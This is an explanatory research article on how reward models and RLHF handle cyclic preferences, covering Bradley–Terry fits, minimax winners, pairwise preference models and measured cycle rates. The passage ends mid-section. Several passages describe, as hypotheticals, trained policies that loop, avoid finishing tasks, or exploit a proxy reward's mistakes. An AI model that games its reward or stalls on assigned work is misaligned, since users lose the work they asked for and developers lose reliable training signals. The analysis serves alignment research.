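# Do Reward Models Trained on Cyclic Preferences Produce Looping or Avoidant Policies, and Can Training Curves Show It?

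## What are cyclic preferences, looping and avoidance?

Preferences are cyclic, or intransitive, when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Groups can produce them by voting, and individual people and AI judges sometimes have them too. They are a problem for AI training because the usual method turns people's comparisons into one score per answer, and scores always rank answers in order, so they can't represent a cycle. One worry is that a system trained on such scores might never settle, might loop, or might put off finishing its task.

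Three annotators are enough to make a cycle. Suppose they compare three answers to the same question, and the first ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each comparison is decided two to one. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the group has no favourite, because for every answer there is another that two of the three annotators prefer. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the same three rankings in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* to show how a cycle arises in the preferences behind a language model.

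Each win probability in the example is 2/3, so the cycle margin *a*, the amount above one half, is 1/6. This is the largest margin a symmetric three-way cycle can have if every person ranks the answers consistently. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three links, so the three win probabilities add up to at most 2. A larger margin requires some people whose own preferences are cyclic. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, any set of answers with a longer cycle also contains a three-way cycle, so longer cycles need no separate treatment.

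The usual explanation for one person's cyclic preferences is that the person looks at different features when comparing different pairs. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, predicted cyclic preferences wherever people judge by numerous criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off; B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A beats B on intelligence and money, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and money. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they chose the candidate who was better on more features.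 The other 45 ranked the candidates without a cycle, 21 of them simply by intelligence.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes another way cyclic preferences can arise. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are noisy, so she picks the brighter applicant only when the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 115, 117 and 120 and seven, three and no years of experience, the first beats the second and the second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on IQ. Tversky then built a series of gambles with the same pattern, each with a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the last. One subject explained that he chose by the prize when two gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. Asked whether that might produce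 a cycle, he thought not, but wasn't sure.

These experiments were small, and Tversky's eight main subjects had already leaned towards the pattern in a screening session. Tversky also listed May's study among those that had found no significant violation of transitivity. *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) allowed for error in each choice and found that very few people repeated a cyclic pattern. Experiments can provoke cycles in some individuals, but it would be rash to assume that most annotators have them.

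Researchers can also build cycles on purpose. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four answers to each prompt on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The paper selects three of the answers and compares each pair on a different quality, so that every answer wins once and loses once, as in the marriage problem. Most of what follows applies to cycles from any source, because the training data records only which answer won.

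### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, describes the three-stage recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained in this stage is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, alongside methods that reward answers that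 can be checked for correctness. The recipe is much the same for robots and game-playing agents, except that people compare stretches of behaviour.

A comparison carries little information. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before they fit the reward model. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert stresses that the winner need not be a good answer, only better than the other one.

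To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(x) is the score of answer x, the model sets the probability that x beats y to

P(x beats y) = σ(*r*(x) − *r*(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give one half, a gap of about 0.69 gives the two-to-one odds of the three annotators, and a gap of 3 gives roughly 95 per cent. The training loss for one comparison is

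loss = −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)).

Suppose the network has scored x three points above y. If the annotator also picks x, the loss is about 0.05. If the annotator picks y, the loss is about 3.05, and the next training step pulls the two scores together. The network ends up with the scores that minimise the average loss over all comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a likelihood to maximise. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss.

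The last stage trains the policy π to make

average of *r*(y) over the policy's answers − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

as large as possible. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. It is the average, over answers that the policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference does. The KL weight τ sets the price of moving. With a large τ the policy hardly leaves the reference, and with a τ near zero it piles nearly all its probability on whatever scores highest. Developers want the penalty because the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgement, and a policy that chases it too hard tends to find its mistakes.

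Now feed the three annotators' votes into this machinery. Three scores would have to satisfy both of these lines:

A over B and B over C: *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C), and so *r*(A) > *r*(C).
C over A: *r*(C) > *r*(A).

When preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can put every winning answer above the answer it beats. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses this contradiction to argue for dropping reward models altogether. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that such a set of scores exists whenever there are no ties and no cycles. The software raises no error when preferences are cyclic. It still returns three scores, which the next section describes.

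### Training once or training again and again

How training behaves depends heavily on how often developers repeat the pipeline. In one-shot training, they collect comparisons once, fit one reward model and train one policy against it. The scores and the reference policy stay fixed throughout, so the objective has a single best policy as long as τ is above zero. The optimiser may oscillate on its way to that policy or stop before reaching it.

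Developers often repeat the process of collecting comparisons and training on them. Lambert explains that they want "on-policy" comparisons, between answers from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently and a reward model is most useful when its training data resembles the text it will score. He cites Meta's language model Llama 2, which used 14 stages of data collection. Each new batch can then contain answers that previous rounds of training made more common.

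Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model rates each answer by comparison with the other answers in its training data, so the best-fitting scores depend on which policy wrote those answers. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, C has the best record when most opponents are A, and A has the best record when most are B. Training the policy towards the current best answer and collecting new comparisons from it may therefore change which answer is best.

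Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe the feedback with a few adjustable quantities that the later sections also use. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of compared answers that comes from the current policy. The reference refresh α is how far the reference policy moves towards the current policy after each round, from 0 (it stays where it was) to 1 (the new policy replaces it). The update strength β, the inverse of a KL weight, sets how strongly one round moves the policy. With λ and α both at zero, every round poses the same problem, so repetition adds nothing. Chen and colleagues mainly study a method that works directly on win probabilities, without a separate reward model, so their results may not apply directly to the pipeline above.

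### Looping and avoidance

The suspicion that cyclic preferences lead to looping predates machine learning. In the classic version, set out by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with B, they will pay a little to swap it for A, then a little more to swap A for C, and then pay again to get B back. Even without payments, a procedure that keeps comparing pairs and moving to the preferred option never ends. A more cautious person might foresee this and refuse to trade at all. In both cases, the agent itself has cyclic preferences and meets the options in pairs. A policy trained on a reward model instead learns from scores, which cannot contain the cycle. The questions of whether it loops and whether it avoids therefore each need to be divided into narrower questions before anyone can answer them.

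Training-time cycling happens over rounds of training. For example, saved copies of the policy (checkpoints) might answer mostly A at round 10, mostly C at round 20, mostly B at round 30 and mostly A again at round 40. Any one of these checkpoints could be an ordinary assistant, and a user who used only the one from round 20 would not notice the cycling. Establishing this kind of cycling requires comparing checkpoints over time and showing that the policy returns to earlier behaviour, since a policy that drifts from A to C and stays there has changed without cycling.

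A within-episode loop happens in a single run of a trained policy whose weights no longer change. For example, a robot drives round the same block until its time is up, or a software agent opens and closes the same file forty times. A record of the states the agent passed through can show the loop, but not whether an earlier checkpoint behaved the same way. Nor does a loop show that the preferences behind the reward were cyclic, because scores without a cycle can also make looping more rewarding than reaching the goal.

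Avoidance also covers two behaviours. An agent may fail to finish, either by hovering near the goal or by keeping the ball and never shooting. To explain this, one would compare the returns from finishing and from carrying on, using both learned return (the total reward according to the reward model) and true return (the total according to the real objective). If the learned return is higher for carrying on, the agent is doing what its training rewarded. If it is lower, the agent may not have learned to finish yet.

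The other behaviour, avoidance, is declining to choose. Asked to pick between two options, a system answers "neither" or stays with what it already has. This need not leave a task unfinished, since a refusal can be a complete answer. Researchers can test for avoidance by offering the system pairs of options along with a way to decline, then checking whether it declines more often when the options form a cycle than when they are merely hard to tell apart. A robot that never reaches its goal is not evidence of avoidance, nor can we draw conclusions about robots from a chatbot that says "I'd rather not choose".

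### The minimax winner

If no answer beats all the others, what should a policy trained on a cycle do? Rock-paper-scissors suggests a reply. Anyone who always plays rock loses to paper, and the other two fixed choices fare no better. A player who picks each with probability one third wins half the time against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. That mixture is the minimax winner, which in general is a mixture of options that no other option or mixture beats more than half the time. In symbols, it is the mixture *p* that solves

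max over *p* of min over *q* of P(*p* beats *q*),

where *q* is any rival mixture. Swamy and colleagues note that a minimax winner always exists, and that it comes to the same thing as choosing the highest-scoring option when a reward function does explain the preferences. Game theorists would recognise it as a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to give the answer that the annotators prefer.

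The three annotators' cycle works like rock-paper-scissors, except that each answer beats the next only two thirds of the time. Against A, an equal mixture of A, B and C wins half the time when it draws A, one third of the time when it draws B and two thirds when it draws C, which averages to one half. It also wins half the time against B and against C. If A's share rises to one half and the other two fall to a quarter each, C beats the mixture about 54 per cent of the time. When the margins are unequal, the best mixture, or minimax winner, is no longer one third each, but Liu and colleagues note that all three answers keep some share. A cycle among lower-ranked answers doesn't affect the minimax winner. In one of their examples, a fourth answer beats three cyclic ones with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the votes, and the minimax winner is that fourth answer alone.

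A policy that randomly mixes its answers can look like one that loops. If it has settled on giving A, B and C one third of the time each, it might answer A, then C, then B when asked the same question three times, even though its weights haven't changed. In a cycling policy, each checkpoint can give nearly always the same answer, but that answer changes between checkpoints, so each answer's share averages one third only over many rounds of training. Telling the two apart requires sampling each checkpoint many times before comparing it with the next.

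## What reward does a model learn from comparisons that form a cycle?

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. A group of consistent rankers can't produce a cycle this strong, but an AI judge could, and so could a dataset built for the purpose. The Bradley–Terry fit then depends on only one other thing, which is how often each pair turns up in the training data. Write w_AB, w_BC and w_CA for the three shares, which add up to 1. The average loss is

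L = −w_AB log σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) − w_BC log σ(*r*(B) − *r*(C)) − w_CA log σ(*r*(C) − *r*(A)).

Raising *r*(A) a little has two effects. It reduces the loss on comparisons of A with B, at a rate of w_AB · e_AB, where e_AB = 1 − σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong outcome. It also increases the loss on comparisons of C with A, at a rate of w_CA · e_CA. At the lowest point of the loss these effects cancel. The same argument for B and C gives

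w_AB · e_AB = w_BC · e_BC = w_CA · e_CA.

A pair that appears half as often therefore has twice the predicted error. The only other constraint is that the three score gaps sum to zero around the loop, as the gaps between any three numbers do.

If all three pairs are equally common, the three errors are equal, so the three gaps are equal too. Since the gaps add up to zero, each one is zero, and A, B and C get the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance for either answer in every comparison, and the loss stays at ln 2, about 0.693, however long training runs. The three annotators' two-to-one cycle also gives equal scores, because their votes don't favour any answer overall.

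A policy trained on equal scores has no reason to move. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the KL penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(*r*(y)/τ),

and when every score is the same this is just the reference policy. If the reference gives each answer one third, the policy happens to sit on the minimax winner. If the reference gives A 70 per cent, B 20 and C 10, the policy stays there too, although always answering C would beat it 75 per cent of the time.

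### When one pair is rarer than the others

Now let 40 per cent of the comparisons be A against B, 40 per cent B against C, and only 20 per cent C against A. The first two gaps must be equal, because those pairs have equal shares. Call each of them g, so that *r*(C) − *r*(A) = −2g. With u = e^g, the condition on the errors reduces to u³ = u² + 2, which gives u ≈ 1.696 and g ≈ 0.528. The rest is arithmetic:

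| Comparison | Share of data | Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the actual winner | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.4 | 0.528 | 62.9% | 0.148 |
| B beats C | 0.4 | 0.528 | 62.9% | 0.148 |
| C beats A | 0.2 | −1.056 | 25.8% | 0.148 |

The loss falls to about 0.642, and the reward model picks the right winner in 80 per cent of the comparisons. Those two figures would give a developer no reason to suspect a cycle. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference, the policy answers A about 52 per cent of the time, B about 30 per cent and C about 18 per cent. At τ = 0.1, it answers A 99.5 per cent of the time. But C always beats A, so a policy that always answers C would beat this one 99.5 per cent of the time.

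A became the favourite only because annotators rarely compared it with the answer that beats it. The favourite would be B if A against B were the rarest pair, and C if B against C were. The rarest pair always has the largest error, and since the gaps add up to zero, its gap has to be negative unless all the gaps are zero. A negative gap means the reward model ranks that pair backwards. It can rank more than one pair backwards. If 80 per cent of the comparisons are A against B and the other pairs have 10 per cent each, A scores about 2.26 above B and C lands exactly halfway between them, which is wrong for both of C's comparisons. Ranking the answers A, B, C would have been right more often, but at a higher loss.

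The imbalance can also arise by chance. If a developer collects 300 comparisons at random, the three pairs might appear 105, 100 and 95 times. A's score would then be about 0.1 ahead, and at τ = 0.1 the policy would answer A 58 per cent of the time. Swamy and colleagues argue more generally that the data breaking these ties is so noisy that the choice is arbitrary, and that a tiny difference in scores can produce a completely different policy. In a real network, training on other prompts may also break the tie, because the same weights score the answers to every prompt. If longer answers tend to win on other prompts, the longest of A, B and C could get the highest score.

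A fixed scalar reward contains either an order or a tie, depending on how the comparisons were sampled, rather than a weakened version of the cycle. Training once on that reward makes the policy favour an arbitrary answer or leaves it unchanged, and in neither case does the policy cycle during training. It could cycle if developers retrain on answers from the new policy, because that changes the mix of comparisons.

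### Missing the minimax winner

Swamy and colleagues prove that reward-based RLHF can miss the minimax winner, using a cycle with unequal margins. A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B always beats C, and C always beats A. In the proof, they take the fitted scores to be 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then gives A and C equal shares at every KL weight, whereas the minimax winner gives A and B 5/12 each and C 1/6.

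Those scores are a simplification. If all three pairs are equally common, the exact Bradley–Terry fit is about −0.42 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. This strengthens the argument, because C now scores above A, so the policy gives C a larger share than A when it should give C a much smaller one.

With equal sampling, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. B wins 65 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 per cent and A wins 35 per cent. B ranks first because it beats C by a wide margin, even though it loses to A 70 per cent of the time.

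The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO scores answer y as τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is still one number per answer, so it can't represent a cycle any better than a reward model can. In the same example, the uniform reference has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner, whatever the KL weight. Giving C a small probability reduces the loss on "B beats C" but increases the loss on "C beats A" by more. DPO therefore can't converge to the minimax winner.

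The theorem shows only that this can happen. When the cycle is symmetric and the reference is uniform, reward-based training gets the right answer, but it does so by leaving the reference unchanged. A slight imbalance in the sampling is enough to make the answer wrong.

### Measuring how badly a scalar reward fits

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a way to measure how far preferences are from fitting any scalar reward. The method converts each win probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and adds these up around the cycle. If a scalar reward fits the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards, so the sum is zero. For the three annotators' cycle, the sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08.

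They then prove that if the sum is not zero, the network's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least an amount that grows with the square of the sum, however well the network trains. The proof assumes that the reward model's probabilities are no more extreme than the real ones, which seems a mild condition. This lower bound is conservative. For the two-to-one cycle, it is a little under a third of the best scalar reward's actual excess loss.

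A reward model scores features that it extracts from the text, so two answers with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers described by two yes-or-no features: yes/no, no/yes and yes/yes. A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it predicts an even split between them, although annotators favor one of them two to one. With both features it can distinguish all three answers, but then it has to fit the whole cycle. Dong and colleagues also show that the excess loss splits exactly into a part caused by merging answers and a part caused by preferences that no score can reconcile. Their bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as the features get richer.

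In their experiments, on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Richer features need not be harmful in themselves, since with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring layer, a reward model could ignore any extra feature, and its best attainable loss shouldn't go up. The total presumably rises beyond the intermediate number because of limited data or how the models were built and trained. Coarser features stop the reward model from distinguishing the answers in a cycle, but the cycle remains in people's preferences.

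### Models that keep the cycle

A pairwise preference model takes two answers and returns the probability that one beats the other. Nothing forces its predictions to come from a single score per answer, so it can give A over B, B over C and C over A 80 per cent each. The lowest loss it can reach is the entropy of the votes, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), while a scalar reward stays at 0.693 on any symmetric cycle with equal sampling. The difference depends heavily on the margin:

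| Win probability on each link | Cycle margin *a* | Scalar reward | Pairwise model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
| 66.7% | 0.167 | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.057 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

For a small margin *a*, the gap between the scalar and pairwise losses is roughly 2*a*². Halving the margin cuts the gap to a quarter, so weak cycles are hard to distinguish from noise. The gap also shrinks when cycles are a small part of the data. If one comparison in twenty belonged to a cycle in which each preference held 80 per cent of the time, and scores explained the rest, the overall gap would be about 0.01. A scalar loss of 0.693 isn't enough to identify a cycle, because random labels produce it too. On held-out comparisons, a pairwise model can get below 0.693 if the preferences are cyclic, but not if the labels are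 random.

The simplest pairwise model puts both answers into one language model and asks which is better. This has two drawbacks. Comparing every pair among K answers takes on the order of K² runs of the network, and the prediction can change when the answers swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both with their General Preference Model. The network reads each answer once and turns it into a list of coordinates. In the two-coordinate version, the log-odds that x beats y are

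s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping x and y only flips the sign, so the two probabilities add up to one. If every answer has the same second coordinate, the formula reduces to a difference between scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The model can represent a cycle by placing the three answers on a circle, with A at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. The log-odds that one answer beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. That angle is 120 degrees from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so each answer beats the next with the same probability, which is 80 per cent if the scale factor is 1.6. The model can learn this factor from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates per answer are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among k answers.

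Zhang and colleagues tested this on four cyclic datasets made from UltraFeedback, each with a different trio of qualities. The General Preference Model picked the right winner in 100 per cent of comparisons on all four, and the Bradley–Terry model in 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. They compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which seems too harsh. Any strict ranking of a three-way cycle gets one or two of the three comparisons right, so a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot exceed 66.7 per cent, and three of the four results came close to that. The test comparisons differed from the training comparisons but came from the same datasets, so the perfect scores show that the General Preference Model can represent a cycle, but are little evidence of whether it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

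On RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, the General Preference Model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with Gemma-2B as its base, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with Llama-3.1-8B. These gains may not come from cycles in the training data, since the model's extra coordinates might help for other reasons. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found little of this advantage on RewardBench 2, where the task is to choose among four answers. The best General Preference Model scored 56.4 per cent on Gemma, against 55.9 for Bradley–Terry, and both scored 70.1 on Llama.

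### A score plus a cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows that the General Preference Model can fail to represent a fourth answer, D, that beats all three members of a cycle. With two coordinates, D beats only answers in the half circle ahead of it, but the members of a cycle must be spread around the full circle, so D can't beat them all. Four coordinates can represent both the cycle and D, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of coordinates, some arrangement of a cycle leaves no position from which D beats every member.

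The paper's alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the circular part:

s(x, y) = *r*(x) − *r*(y) + cyclic term.

A high enough *r*(D) puts D above the others, and the cyclic term still represents the cycle among A, B and C. In models trained on synthetic data of exactly this shape, accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50 to 75 per cent and then to 100. The plateau at 75 per cent is what one would expect from a model that has learned only that D ranks above the others, since it would get D's three comparisons right and guess on the other three. The hybrid model got past this plateau sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A General Preference Model with two coordinates never captured the cycle.

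On RewardBench 2, the hybrid model averaged 57.6 per cent with Gemma and 71.0 with Llama, only 1.2 and 0.9 points above the best of the other models. In the paper's ablation tests, removing the limit on the length of the coordinate vectors from a larger Llama version gave 71.3 per cent, more than any complete model. If removing a supposedly useful part can add as much as half a point, a lead of 0.9 is weak evidence that the gain came from splitting off the cycle.

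The size of the cyclic term also doesn't measure how cyclic the data is. The term separates cleanly from the ordinary ranking only if the coordinates average zero over all answers, and the researchers report that they don't. In one Gemma model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, for vectors of length 1, so part of the ordinary ranking had probably ended up in the cyclic term.

Even a pairwise preference model that captures the cycle perfectly yields a scalar reward if the policy is trained to beat a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. The reward is each answer's average win rate against that opponent, which the policy maximises subject to the KL penalty. In the 80 per cent cycle, if the opponent always answers A, then C gets a reward of 0.8, A 0.5 and B 0.2, so the policy moves towards C and stays there. Zhang and colleagues start from an objective of this kind but repeat the training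 with each new policy as the next opponent.

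## How common are cycles in real preference data?

A count of cycles is hard to interpret without knowing how many would appear by chance. If an annotator has no preference among three answers and decides each pairwise comparison by flipping a fair coin, there are eight equally likely outcomes. Six of them rank the answers and two form a cycle, one in each direction, so on average a quarter of such trios would be cyclic.

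A judge who has a ranking but sometimes makes mistakes also produces cycles. If the judge gets each comparison right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a trio of answers forms a cycle with probability *p*(1 − *p*). That is 9 per cent of trios at 90 per cent accuracy, and just under 5 per cent at 95. Collecting more votes doesn't help when people like the answers equally, because a majority of 101 voters is still equally likely to favour either answer, though usually by a smaller percentage margin.

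Real cycles are also easy to miss. If one annotator, chosen at random for each pair, votes on the pairs in the three annotators' two-to-one cycle, the three votes form a cycle only a third of the time. Coin flips would form one a quarter of the time.

The direction of cycles is more useful than their number for telling real cycles from errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model with independent errors, any three answers are equally likely to cycle in either direction, whereas a real cyclic preference produces more cycles in one direction. The seventeen cycles in May's marriage experiment look real because they all went the same way. If errors had caused them, about half would have gone the other way.

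### People

May chose his candidates to provoke a cycle, so the 27 per cent of his students who had cyclic preferences is not an estimate for ordinary choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that repeated cycles were rare. The rate among people who compare AI answers is hard to estimate, mostly because developers of large datasets seldom collect all three comparisons needed to detect a cycle among three answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke is compared with only 14 others. If the pairings were random, two jokes compared with the same third joke would have about a 1 in 300 chance of being compared with each other.

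Some human preference data can't contain a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human judgements of long answers from three sources. By far the largest, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. One comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these comparisons can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do.

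If each annotator ranks the options consistently, their pooled preferences can form a cycle only when their rankings differ in particular ways. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. A ranking that favours children and pregnant women accounted for 59 per cent of comparisons, one that favours doctors and executives for 26 per cent, and a third for 15 per cent. A bloc of 59 per cent wins every majority vote if its members stick to their ranking, so a majority cycle could arise only if they departed from it on some pairs.

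### The probability of a cycle among many answers

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With at least three annotators and *n* answers, the probability that majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The proof assumes that each annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers and draws it independently of the others. In the simplest case, which voting theorists call impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely, and the same constants work for any number of annotators.

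Three annotators can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 (1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. If a longer list of n answers is divided into separate trios and the rankings are random, the order within each trio is independent of the order within the others, so the probability that no trio is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3). With 120 answers, this is about 10 per cent. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 90 per cent, and probably higher, because the calculation ignores overlapping trios.

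Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with probability proportional to weight. The theorem holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, but its constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of annotators.

In the Luce model, an annotator ranks x above y with probability λ_x / (λ_x + λ_y), where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with log λ as the score, so one reward model could fit the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. For a fixed list of answers with unequal weights, they disappear as the number of annotators grows. Under impartial culture, the population also has no cycles, because it is evenly split on every pair. The theorem therefore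 shows that a small panel will probably produce cycles even if the population has none. This is a narrower result than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences.

Real data only partly meet the assumptions. Annotators usually compare a few pairs instead of ranking the full list. Bounded weights also rule out hopelessly bad answers, so a list that mixes correct answers with gibberish would nearly violate that condition. But a language model can give an enormous number of answers to one prompt, many of them about equally good, so a small panel's preferences would very likely contain a cycle among some of them.

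Whether any single answer beats all the rest matters more for training, because such an answer is the minimax winner regardless of any cycles among the others. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that the probability that such an answer exists goes to zero. With three annotators, it falls roughly as 1/√n, which is much slower.

### AI judges

AI judges are easier to study, because they will compare every pair as often as researchers like. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, another set of rated answers, and varied the order of the answers to limit position bias. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was intransitive 10.8 per cent of the time overall and 8.5 per cent on instruction following. (Researchers have also built cyclic comparisons out of HelpSteer ratings, but those are no guide to how common cycles are.)

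In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured cycles on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good answer and three worse ones. Judges compared all six pairs of answers, and a prompt counted as conflicted if the results contained any cycle. The average rate of conflicted prompts was 4.9 per cent, and the highest was 6.7 per cent. Random guessing would have given 62.5 per cent. A judge with a fixed ranking of the four answers would reach the 4.9 per cent average if each comparison had only a 1.7 per cent chance of being reversed.

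The judge's prompt also changes the cycle rate. Four prompts for one judge, Qwen3-32B, gave rates from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the more accurate prompts produced more cycles. *Taming the Judge* calls this a fundamental dilemma between accuracy and consistency, but four prompts are weak evidence for such a general claim. Ties may explain the pattern instead. The judge can declare a tie, which counts as a failure to pick the good answer but can't form part of a cycle, so a prompt that encourages ties would lower both accuracy and the cycle rate. A low cycle rate also doesn't prove good judgement, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

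### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair among 50 items, using four prompt wordings, both orders of each pair, and random labels. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A model that picks A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent, fails the test but has no cycle. Nearly every combination of model and task showed more violations than sampling noise would produce, and the excess remained when the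 researchers held the wording and order fixed. Some violations were true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The table gives the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, in percentage points, beyond what noise would produce:

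| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |

OLMo, the smallest model, was the least consistent on every task, and the newer, larger Gemma was more consistent than the older one. The newer Qwen had almost no excess on city populations but more than twice as much as its predecessor on moral dilemmas. Consistency seems to improve with capability more reliably on tasks that have a right answer. These models have at most 35 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the most capable systems.

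Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and switches between them from one answer to the next, much like a panel of annotators. This mixture often predicted held-out comparisons better than a single ranking did. On city populations, it also revealed specific mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes placed Denver third among the 50 cities and sometimes 41st. But a mixture doesn't explain Gemma 4 31B's choices on moral dilemmas, which failed the test even though the fit produced only one ranking. That model may weigh different features in different pairs, as Tversky's employer did. The test is also approximate, since it assumes that a pair's win probability depends on the gap between the two items' average win rates.

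### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Counting cycles throws away the strength of each preference. The Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, applied to ranking, keeps it. Let Y_ij be the strength of the preference for i over j, for example the log-odds that i wins. The method finds the scores *s* that minimise the total of

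(Y_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

over all compared pairs. The gaps between scores are the part that a ranking explains, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

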